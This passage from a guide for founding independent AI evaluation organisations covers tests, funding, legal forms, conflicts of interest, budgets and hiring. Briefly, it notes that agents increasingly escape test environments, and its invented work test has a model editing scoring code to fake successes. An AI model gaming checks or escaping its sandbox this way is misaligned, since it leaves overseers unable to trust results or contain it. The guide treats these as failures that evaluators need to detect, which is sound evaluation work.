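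Pour put equal weight on ordinary software engineering. An evaluator has to start many virtual machines (simulated computers) and clear each one before the next run, because files left behind by one attempt may help another. Inspect now saves a new team some of this work, but agents have become better at escaping their test environments, so a careless setup is more dangerous than it was in 2024.

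He also advised founders to spend their time writing tests and talking to the people who would use them, rather than explaining how important tests are. If a partner can't accommodate the ideal version of a test, a smaller one is better than nothing. This is mostly right, but an evaluator shouldn't make concessions that leave the result meaningless. Two days with a heavily filtered model, for example, wouldn't be enough for even a small capability test.

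Pour, of Harmony, complained in 2024 that evaluations were still voluntary. That is now only partly true, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of particularly powerful models to test them. But the Act doesn't guarantee outside evaluators any work, so a founder can't rely on it to bring in customers. Pour also complained that nobody has a principled way to choose which risks to measure or to say how well the tests cover them, and that complaint still looks correct.

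### Building a test or running an existing one

NAAIMES expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests, and its guide covers existing ones, although many founders will want to build their own test because it makes the organisation look distinctive. Inspect and Moonshot, another evaluation tool, come with many existing tests installed. The guide suggests surveying the public tests and then reading individual questions to check what each test really measures. The evaluator should also look at each test's difficulty, number and variety of questions, cost and earlier results, and the chance that models have trained on the answers. A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them.

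The French institute INESIA offers advice for evaluators with limited resources. INESIA opened in January 2025 and brings together four French bodies, including the testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). INESIA's post, *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, answers a question the network had left open earlier in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends first establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The evaluator then starts with light tests to see whether there is a signal worth pursuing, and states the limitations in its report.

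Suppose a Kenyan bank wants to launch a customer assistant in Swahili and has to decide whether the model's existing safeguards against fraud are enough. It agrees in advance to add a filter if the model helps fraudsters much more often in Swahili than in English. The evaluator can translate an existing set of harmful requests, send both versions to the model, and ask Swahili speakers to check a sample of the automated grades. If the difference is large, the bank adds the filter, and the evaluator doesn't need to build a new test. A new test makes sense if the existing requests leave out scams the bank faces, such as mobile-money fraud, or if the model refuses all of them because they are familiar.

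INESIA's advice works less well when a light test finds nothing, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. For the bank, a few hours of rephrasing requests might justify stopping, but a test for biological weapons risks would need far more work.

Automation also affects what evaluators choose to build. NAAIMES warns that it favours whatever a machine can score easily, even if that is only loosely related to what the evaluator cares about. For example, counting refusals is easy, but the bank needs to know whether the answers would help a fraudster. The guide therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

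### A twelve-month plan for a team of four

The Swahili project would suit four founders. One could talk to users and funders, one could build the software, one could contribute knowledge of the language and local fraud, and one could design the experiments and write the reports. The plan below is illustrative and assumes the team starts with public models and a year's funding.

| Months | Milestone | Sign that the plan is failing | Response |
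|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A named user says which result would change its decision; the team runs existing tests on five public models | No user can name such a result | Change the user or the risk before building anything |
| 4–6 | The team finishes a small new test, if one is needed, and publishes a pilot report | No one uses the result: three intended readers see it and none acts or asks for more | Ask them what was missing; drop the project if they still wouldn't act |
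| 7–9 | The team reruns the test on the newest models, keeps some questions private and publishes the full results | The test is saturated before publication | Report that finding, then add harder attacks or retire the test |
| 10–12 | Two customers of different kinds pay for work | One developer is the only customer | Delay hiring and find another source of income before taking more of its work |

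In the first quarter, the team should decide how large a difference it needs to detect. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may not be better. A team would need roughly 1,250 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 83% and 87% at the usual 5% significance level, or fewer if it compares the models question by question. But if the bank's model helped with 5% of fraud requests in English and 15% in Swahili, about 140 requests per language would be enough. A small team should therefore look for decisions that depend on large differences.

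Running the tests could cost very little or take up a substantial part of the budget. Short questions to a chat model are cheap, but agents cost more because they take many steps and use far more tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine tests, or roughly $500 for each combination. But a single run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model before savings from reusing stored text. At that price, two runs on each of five models would cost about $28,000. *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs* recommends fixing the comparisons in advance and repeating runs when a model's answers vary. It reports that two runs already remove most of the variation between runs, so the team could save a third run for results that might change the user's decision.

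Fundraising has to start before the pilot report is ready. Apollo aimed to always have at least six months' funding in hand, and a team that starts in January with twelve months' funding and raises nothing will reach that limit at the end of June. The founder who deals with funders should probably reserve half of the second quarter for fundraising, and the other three should plan their work without counting on that time.

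A saturated safeguard test needs careful interpretation, because it may be good news for the bank if every model refuses every request. The team should publish the result and describe how hard it tried to get the models to comply, but it shouldn't keep selling the test as a way to choose between models.

Dependence on one developer is the hardest sign of failure to recognise, because it may look like success. The developer pays on time, offers better access and asks for more work, so the founders stop looking for other customers. By the end of the year they can't afford to publish findings that would end the contract. Income from a bank, a government institute or a grant can make it easier to say no to the developer, even if each source pays less.

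## Choosing a legal form and a source of income

Whoever funds a small evaluator can close it by withholding money. That funder may be a developer, a donor, an investor or a parent company, depending on how the founders set up the organisation. The founders should choose a legal form and a source of income together, because the form limits whose money they can take.

### Four legal forms

The table compares the usual options. It describes US practice, and the details vary by state and country.

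| | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company | Unit inside a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | A board; it has no owners | Directors, whom shareholders normally elect | Directors, whom shareholders normally elect | The parent firm's executives |
| Money it can raise | Donations, grants and fees | Investment, fees and some grants | Investment and fees | The parent's budget and clients' fees |
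| What it can pay staff | Market salaries if it can afford them, but no shares | Salaries and shares | Salaries and shares | The parent's pay scale, sometimes with shares in the parent |
| Whose displeasure could end it | A few large donors | Investors or main customers | Investors or main customers | The parent, or a client the parent wants to keep |
| Example | METR | Apollo Research | Vals AI | Faculty, at Accenture |

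A nonprofit cannot offer shares, which are a large part of what AI companies pay, so it has to match their value in cash or find people who will accept less. Having no shares also protects it, because nobody can buy the organisation by buying them.

A public benefit corporation gives weaker protection than its name suggests. The public can't do much if the directors neglect its stated purpose. In Delaware, where many US companies register, only shareholders can sue. A founder who wants firmer protection has to write it into the company's rules, for example by requiring an independent director's consent to any sale of the company.

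Turning a nonprofit into a company is also easier than the reverse. A nonprofit can sell its assets to a new company at a fair price, whereas a company that wants to become a nonprofit has to buy out its investors or persuade them to give up their shares. Founders who are unsure should probably start as a nonprofit, perhaps under a fiscal sponsor, as Apollo did.

### What METR, Apollo, Vals AI and Faculty chose

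METR depends on donations. According to CNBC (2026), it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and if each cost $333,000 a year, as in the invented budget below, $71 million would support 50 people for more than four years.

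METR's listed donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and CNBC reports that it took none for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

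Despite these rules, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers the concern about the companies themselves, but a ban on gifts from employees doesn't cover a donor who has invested in a developer. An evaluator that relies on donations should therefore ask large donors what investments they hold.

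In January 2026, Apollo left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said it did this partly because demand was growing and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. The new company raised money in a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. Apollo said investors wanted more shares than it was selling, but it didn't announce how much it raised. The money was for a product team, which started with tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. Philanthropic funding would continue to pay for part of the research and governance work.

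Donors had paid for much of what Apollo already owned. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023. So the company couldn't just take the nonprofit's research and software. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that price. Apollo says it had told foundations all along that it might make this change. Any founder who might convert later should also tell funders from the start, and should keep records of which grant paid for which work.

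To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also be a mission seat. Mission directors would be outnumbered two to one on a board of either size, so without a veto they can mainly object or resign in public. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

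The software may create a worse conflict of interest than the investors do. Apollo planned to offer it first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and it evaluates some of them. If a developer became a large customer for the software, a harsh evaluation could cost Apollo much more than the next evaluation contract. Apollo has put the product in a separate team, which helps, but the same shareholders still own both teams.

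Vals AI is an ordinary startup. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. Businesses have a reason to pay for its benchmarks. For example, a law firm choosing between two models would want to know which one drafts better contracts. Such a firm has much less reason to pay for a search for rare, catastrophic failures, so investors are a less natural source of money for that work.

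If an evaluator has shareholders, a developer can also try to buy it. thezvi, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Few founders will face such an offer, but while the shares are still worth very little, they should decide who could refuse one.

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, citing its importance and urgency, but said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the same sums as investment in AI safety, so treating them as Faculty's budget would be a mistake. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in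 December 2025.

One advantage of being part of Accenture is that it could keep paying Faculty's staff if Anthropic ended the contract, which a small nonprofit might be unable to do. But Accenture's executives must also consider the joint business with Anthropic, because a harsh report could lose the company more than the evaluation fee.

The open letter on embedded evaluators, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, appeared on 18 September, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. As The Straits Times quotes it, the letter rules out payment by a developer only if it depends on the findings. A fixed fee from Anthropic to Faculty would therefore meet the letter's conditions on money if Accenture had no other business with Anthropic.

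### The argument against letting the developer pay

Under an *auditee-pays* arrangement, the organisation being assessed pays the assessor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the crudest form of bribery. The argument against auditee-pays is mostly about the next contract, though, and it goes roughly like this:

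1. The developer chooses its assessor and can choose a different one next time.
2. The assessor needs the next contract, especially if it has few other clients.
3. A harsh report makes that contract less likely, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.
4. Leniency doesn't require lying. The assessor can agree to a narrower scope, accept a doubtful explanation or describe a major problem as a minor one.
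5. Much of the evidence is confidential, so readers can't easily tell a lenient report from a fair one. Lenient assessors win work without losing credibility, and strict ones lose clients.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned that evaluators who depend on the large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

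Financial auditing provides some evidence for this. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. They also report empirical research showing that such incentives bias audit results in management's favour. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis, and that the bias can be unconscious. Credit rating had a similar problem. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before 2008 the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

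This evidence is good but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fee. The rating agencies also had poor models of the housing market. Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, so an honest auditor might have missed some of the same problems. Enron paid its auditor consulting fees on top of the audit fee, so that case is at least as strong an argument against Accenture's joint business with Anthropic as against Anthropic's payments to Faculty.

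Financial auditors also work under protections that AI evaluators mostly lack. Companies often have to undergo an audit, the terms are fairly standard, and regulators oversee the auditors. An AI developer can usually decline an assessment. Having the assessed company pay the assessor is therefore probably more dangerous in AI, even if the people involved are just as honest.

Philanthropy, the main alternative to developer payments, has its own problems. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. Donors also have interests. A foundation that worries about AI takeover will pay for tests of deception but may not care whether a model gives bad medical advice. An evaluator that depends on this foundation might overestimate takeover risk, for much the same reason that a developer's contractor might overlook it. But a donor usually doesn't sell the model being tested, so it has a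 less direct reason to want a favourable verdict. Having several donors with different concerns would reduce the problem further.

Some evaluators that refuse money from developers still accept other valuable things from them. METR, for example, uses significant amounts of free tokens from AI companies, both for evaluations and for its research and engineering. It doesn't count these as funding, while OpenAI lists API credits (free use of its models through its programming interface) as a form of compensation. Tokens for testing the developer's own model are more like the documents a company gives its auditor, but tokens the evaluator uses for other work do seem like compensation. An evaluator could accept tokens only for testing the developer's model, or at least publish the value of any others it receives.

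The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories with the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, Fortune reports. This makes it harder for those developers to present free access as a favour, though they may still have some choice about who gets it.

An evaluator that refuses both money and tokens from a lab still depends on it for access. METR worked on Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to examine the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. Refusing payment is still worthwhile, because an organisation that loses access can work on something else, whereas one that loses its income may have to close.

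### Pooled funds, levies, governments and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 figures of $19–100 billion for the top companies, each would contribute roughly $10–50 million. Five such companies would contribute $50–250 million a year, enough to support between 12 and 62 evaluators of the size budgeted below. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between developers after a set period so that none grew too close to the company it was assessing.

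This breaks the link between a harsh report and the next contract, provided the developers don't control the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could get it started, but the Forum's members are the companies being evaluated. They could threaten to stop paying if the fund kept choosing evaluators they disliked. Every evaluator would also depend on this one fund for payment, so evaluators would need a way to appeal its decisions. Rotation is also difficult because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work, and there aren't many evaluators.

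There is a small precedent in alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Another organisation is helping to administer the grant. The money is for alignment research rather than assessments of OpenAI, and a developer might give less to a fund that pays people to criticise it.

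A *levy* is a compulsory version of the pooled fund. In principle it is better than a voluntary fund, because developers couldn't withdraw after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. However, it would probably need legislation, so a founder can't count on it for next year's income.

Governments already hire outside evaluators. METR has its European contract, and the UK institute paid Apollo to build tests. A government doesn't lose sales when a report is unfavourable, and it can pay for work that has no commercial buyer, such as tests that involve classified information. But a new minister may have different priorities, and a government that wants its domestic AI industry to grow isn't neutral either. Public funding also varies by country. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's annual funding at £66 million and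 say its US counterpart has substantially fewer resources.

Some US politicians want governments to license evaluators as well. Fathom proposes *independent verification organisations*, which a government would authorise to check whether developers meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included the idea in a federal bill in July 2026, and California's governor later signed two related bills, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Licensing doesn't by itself change who pays, but a lenient evaluator could lose its licence, and that risk might balance its wish to keep a client.

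Insurers have a different reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. In an early precedent, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An AI insurer could likewise charge a developer less after a good independent assessment. But a single AI model, unlike a boiler, could cause losses in many countries at once. An insurer also cares mainly about losses it would have to pay for, so it has little reason to measure a type of harm for which developers aren't legally liable. This is why Koivula and Tlaie think strong liability laws are needed first.

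Brundage and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well these alternatives work, so they don't recommend a specific one. They also mention payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors. For a new evaluator, these payments are probably the most practical option, together with grants and government contracts, because a bank that wants to know whether its AI assistant helps fraudsters can pay for an evaluation now.

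### An invented budget for twelve people

The budget below is invented, but part of it uses published rates. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers $3,850 a week. That is about $200,000 over a full year, which the budget uses as the salary for each of the nine technical staff, including the director. The other three staff handle operations, security and policy.

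| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical salaries | 9 people at $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Other salaries | 3 people at $130,000 | $390,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 25% of salaries | $547,500 |
| Human baselines | 2,400 hours at $100, plus 25% for recruitment and checking | $300,000 |
| Compute | $30,000 a month | $360,000 |
| Security | Separate machines, a secure room and outside testing | $200,000 |
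| Legal advice | Contracts, confidentiality and publication terms | $120,000 |
| Office, accounting, insurance and travel | | $282,500 |
| **Total** | | **$4,000,000** |

Staff account for 68% of the total. If technical salaries had to rise to $300,000 to compete with AI companies, the budget would grow by $1.125 million, more than the combined cost of baselines, compute, security and legal advice. A fellowship stipend is an imperfect guide to salaries because it covers a temporary post of about five months, so founders should treat $200,000 as a low estimate for experienced people.

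Three people attempt each of the 200 tasks used for the human baselines, since one person might be unusually fast or get stuck. Each attempt takes four hours on average, so the 600 attempts take 2,400 hours. The hourly rate depends on the field. At $200 an hour for experienced security specialists, the cost would double to $600,000.

GPT-5.4's time horizon was already longer than four hours, so many of these tasks may be too easy to measure the best models. If the tasks took 16 hours on average, the same design would take 9,600 hours and cost $1.2 million. To save money, the team could use three people on each of 50 tasks and one person on each of the others. This would halve the hours but make the baselines less reliable for most of the set.

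This budget may allow too little for compute. The OpenAI fellowship gives each fellow about $15,000 a month in credits, and the same allowance for nine people would cost $1.62 million a year. The $360,000 in the table would cover only two people at that rate. Free tokens can therefore be worth a lot to a small evaluator, which should count their value when it works out how much it depends on a developer.

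### Surviving the loss of a client

Suppose this organisation also has an income of $4 million a year, including $1.6 million that one developer pays for evaluations, and $2 million in reserves. If the developer leaves and everything else stays the same, the organisation will have a shortfall of $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. Its reserves will cover that for 15 months.

Dividing the reserves by the annual income lost and multiplying by 12 gives the number of months the reserves can cover the loss. This assumes that the other payers stay, that the organisation can spend its reserves on anything, and that the developer wasn't providing anything else for free. The table relaxes these assumptions.

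| What happens | Annual shortfall | Time before reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops paying | $1.6M | 15 months |
| It also withdraws free tokens worth $360,000, which the evaluator then has to buy | $1.96M | About 12 months |
| The developer stops paying, and a donor who gives $800,000 a year leaves too | $2.4M | 10 months |
| The developer stops paying, but half the reserves are for a specific project | $1.6M | 7.5 months |
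| All income stops | $4M | 6 months |

(The second row treats the tokens as an addition to the compute in the budget.)

Fifteen months is probably enough time to find another client or reduce costs gradually, so the directors could risk publishing a report that the developer hates. With $400,000 in reserves they would have only three months, and they might question whether a finding needed to go in the summary. A reasonable rule is to hold unrestricted reserves at least equal to the annual payment from the largest payer, which gives the organisation a year to replace that income. The rule should apply to donors as well, because losing a foundation's $1.6 million does the same damage to the budget.

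Financial reserves can't replace access to models. If the same developer was also the evaluator's only source of unreleased models, the staff would still have salaries for 15 months but might have no frontier assessments to do. An evaluator in this position should keep at least one project running on public models alone, and should start it before the relationship with the developer deteriorates.

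## Which skills are needed and how to hire for them

Staff take up 68% of the invented budget, so a founder who hires the wrong people will have little money left to correct the mistake. To decide whom to hire, the founder can follow one assessment from start to finish and ask, for each job it involves, what would go wrong if nobody on the team could do it.

### The jobs in one assessment

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator four weeks with an unreleased model, and the evaluator wants to know whether it could help someone break into a company's network. A research engineer connects the model to the test software. An experimenter then varies the prompts, tools and budget until the score stops rising. A security specialist judges whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and a statistician works out how many runs the team needs. Someone also has to recruit security professionals for the human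 baseline, pay them and check that they did the tasks properly. If the assessment also covers the developer, an investigator interviews its staff and compares their answers with its records.

The table adds the people who make this work possible or explain it to others. "Borrow" means to use another organisation's employee for a limited time. For example, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person for the three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system.

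| Role | Task | Likely mistake without it | Employ, contract or borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Builds and runs the tests | A bug in a task looks like a weakness in the model | Employ |
| Experimenter | Gets the model to show its full ability | The report calls a capable model harmless | Employ |
| Statistician | Plans comparisons and checks the analysis | Chance or a skewed sample passes for a finding | Contract, then employ |
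| Subject specialist | Judges whether the tasks reflect a real threat | The test measures textbook knowledge | Employ for the main risk, borrow for others |
| Infrastructure engineer | Keeps thousands of runs working at once | Runs fail or interfere with one another | Contract, then employ |
| Security engineer | Protects models, documents and accounts | A leak ends a developer's trust | Contract at first; employ once confidential work is regular |
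| Manager of human baselines | Recruits, pays and checks participants | Unsuitable participants distort the comparison | Employ if baselines are frequent |
| Investigator | Interviews staff and reads records | The evaluator repeats the company's own account | Employ |
| Policy analyst | Finds out which decisions the result could affect | An accurate report answers a question nobody has | Borrow, then employ |
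| Contract lawyer | Negotiates access, liability and publication | The evaluator signs away its right to publish | Contract |
| Editor | Makes the report clear and its claims exact | Readers take a narrow result for a general one | Contract |
| Operations staff | Handle money, hiring and travel | Researchers spend their time on administration | Employ early |

An evaluator should employ the people whose judgement goes into its verdict, since they will have to defend it if the developer objects, and a contractor may have moved on by then. But a small evaluator may have only a few weeks' work a year for a specialist such as a virologist. In that case it makes sense to borrow one from a university, as long as the virologist also checks the final wording of any claim about biology.

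The choice of evaluation methods also affects which roles matter most. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes three methods that the UK institute used. Automated benchmarks are mostly engineering work, while red-teaming needs experts on the relevant threat. Uplift studies need someone to recruit suitable participants, such as novices or computer science students, and someone to analyse the results.

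Statistical mistakes are easy to miss when the data look plentiful. METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers had around 40 participants, up from 16 in the original, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). But some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Recruiting more developers in the same way wouldn't have removed this bias. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest, and calls the method "now unreliable".

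Human baselines can go wrong in a similar way. If a task takes an experienced engineer two hours but takes the participants eight because they have never done such work, the evaluator will record it as an eight-hour task, and a model that completes it will look more capable than it is. METR was already recruiting a "Human Data Lead" in 2023, when it described high-quality feedback on agents' behaviour as a key bottleneck. It also built software for running human participants through its tasks, which METR's *Senior Software Engineer* calls "headless-human".

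Hiring security staff is easy to postpone because their successes are rarely visible. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) from METR. The key was for public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR (2026) investigated with outside security consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information. A new evaluator can also use consultants, but it still needs an employee who knows what each of its systems holds.

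### The mix at existing evaluators

In late November 2026, METR's team page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders, policy staff and advisers. That is one operations person for every three or four technical people, which may be more than founders who come from research expect. METR also hired an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June.

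One person often does several of the jobs in the table. The job described in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* includes running models on tasks, reading the transcripts (records of everything the model did), drawing graphs, writing up conclusions for regulators and the public, and keeping in touch with the developer. For this job, METR requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and treats research taste, project management and writing as welcome extras. For its research posts, METR wants some combination of research and engineering skills but doesn't expect narrowly focused researchers to write much software, according to Teal's copy of the advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

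Apollo Research's evaluation team had 11 named members in late 2025. Apollo's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes testing campaigns about every two weeks, each with thousands of runs across hundreds of environments. Engineers on the team run the tests, look for unusual behaviour, do follow-up experiments and answer the developer's questions. A separate governance team helps turn the findings into recommendations. Apollo also employs software engineers to build internal tools, which it says have greatly sped up its evaluations.

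The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the work more clearly. In AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems and are responsible for reliability and reproducibility. Staff can still move between the two roles. For a post closer to consulting, Transluce wants an engineer who can work out what a government, charity or developer needs and then build an evaluation for it. One of its contracts, with the EU AI Office, is for evaluations of harmful manipulation. For another post, described in *AI Behavior Researcher*, Transluce wants a specialist in child safety or mental health with enough technical skill to develop the tests personally.

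None of these advertisements is for a statistician or an editor. The closest hire to a statistician is Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who joined METR in 2025 and was most recently a data scientist at OpenAI. Lawyers are also hired late. *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* (Joping, 2025) advertised for Apollo's first legal and compliance manager, who could later become its in-house lawyer, when the organisation was more than two years old. It seems reasonable for a small team to buy in editing and legal advice. Doing without a statistician is riskier, because researchers with little statistical training may not realise they need one.

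### Teams of four, twelve and thirty

The numbers below are illustrative. The team of four is the Swahili team described earlier, and the first team of twelve has the staff listed in the invented budget.

| Role | 4 people, testing models | 12 people, testing models | 12 people, auditing practices | 30 people, doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Research engineers and experimenters | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
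| Statisticians | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subject specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure and security engineers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Managers of human baselines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Investigators | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy analysts and editors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In a team of four, the director raises money, talks to users and handles administration, and the team pays for legal and statistical advice by the hour. This works while the team tests public models. An agreement with a developer adds contract terms and security duties that can take up much of the director's week, so the fifth hire should probably be an operations person rather than another engineer.

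The testing team of twelve is large enough to specialise. It hires a statistician because it now compares several models at once, but its operations person can still organise an occasional baseline with contractors.

The auditing team has more investigators than engineers. An audit of whether a developer ran the tests it promised depends on dates, logs and interviews, and the team may not run the model at all. The team still needs technical staff who know what information to request. METR's assessment of the risks from agents inside four companies, for example, used information about how the companies use and monitor their agents, alongside six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. An investigator with an accounting background could find that two documents disagree, but might not see that a change in training had made a reassuring test result meaningless.

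At thirty people, the organisation needs managers and a proper hiring process. It can also have different people build tests and use them in assessments, so that at least one person who looks at a suspicious result did not help design the test.

### Finding and choosing people

Job titles and degrees are poor guides in a field this young. Apollo requires neither a formal background nor industry experience for its evaluations engineers. Emma Abele, whose background was in fluid mechanics, joined METR as chief of staff in 2023 and later became its executive director (METR, *Emma Abele*). Senior infrastructure posts are an exception. METR (2026) requires eight years' experience with cloud systems for the engineer who keeps many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) running at once.

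Evaluators therefore rely heavily on *work tests*, short tasks that resemble the job. Apollo gives applicants a take-home test of about two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews based on tasks from the job and a final interview with the chief executive. It uses no general coding puzzles, and suggests that applicants prepare by running existing tests in Inspect and comparing models. For technical posts, AISI uses one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page.

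METR usually adds an in-person work trial of about two days. METR's *Careers* states that the organisation pays for work tests and trials. A general posting from 2023 described trials of one to four weeks, which would reveal more about how someone works with colleagues. But few people with a job can take a month off, so a long trial favours applicants who are unemployed or still studying. Two days is a sensible compromise, particularly if the applicant spends them working on a real problem with future colleagues.

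Training programmes are another source of staff. Redwood Research refers people who want a fellowship to MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and to the Constellation Astra Fellowship. A mentor who has worked with someone for several months knows far more about them than an interviewer does. But these programmes attract people who already worry about AI risk, so an evaluator that recruits only from them may end up with staff who share the same assumptions.

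Paid outside work can serve the same purpose. METR says it once offered a bounty for new test tasks and told participants that it might consider the best of them for full-time jobs. In the first half of 2026, it moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into permanent roles. This may be the safest way for a small evaluator to hire, because the contractor will have produced something useful even if neither side wants to continue.

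Visas and security clearance can rule out a good candidate, so founders should check them early. METR doesn't have to enter the US lottery for H-1B work visas because it is a nonprofit. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A higher level usually requires at least ten years. An evaluator that wants classified work therefore can't rely on hiring foreign specialists once it has a contract.

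### A work test with a scoring guide

Anthropic expects evaluators to understand, among other things, how evaluations can go wrong. A good work sample for a research engineer or experimenter should test this directly by asking the applicant to check a flawed result. The invented test below takes three hours, and the evaluator pays the applicant for the time.

The applicant receives the records of 30 runs, each on a different computing task, along with the task instructions, the scoring code and a one-line summary: "The model succeeded in 18 of 30 runs (60%)." The evaluator has planted some problems. In three of the successes, the model changed the scoring code instead of doing the task. In another success, it found a solution in a folder that the instructions neither mentioned nor prohibited using. Three of the failures happened because a tool the model needed was missing. The applicant has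 to correct the result, explain it in 300 words to an official who doesn't write software, and propose one further experiment.

Removing the three broken runs leaves 27. The model succeeded in 15 of them (56%) if the doubtful case counts as a success, or 14 (52%) if it doesn't. A strong applicant will notice that the doubtful case matters much less than the small sample, since the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 37% to 72%.

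| What the grader looks for | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Accepts all 18 successes | Finds one or two of the clear cases | Finds all three and discusses the doubtful one |
| Broken runs | Counts them as the model's failures | Finds some of them | Finds all three and suggests rerunning them |
| Corrected result | Repeats 60% | Gives a better figure but no uncertainty | Gives 14 or 15 out of 27, with a reasonable range |
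| Note to the official | Claims more than the runs can show | Is accurate but hard to follow | Is accurate and clear about what remains unknown |
| Next experiment | Asks for "more testing" | Proposes something useful but vague | Says which result would change the conclusion |

Two people grade each answer separately, without seeing the applicant's name. An applicant passes with at least 14 of 20 points and no zero in the scores for cheating and the note. The second condition excludes someone who earns 14 points but tells the official that the model is safe, which 27 runs can't show. Graders should also give credit for real problems that the evaluator didn't plant.

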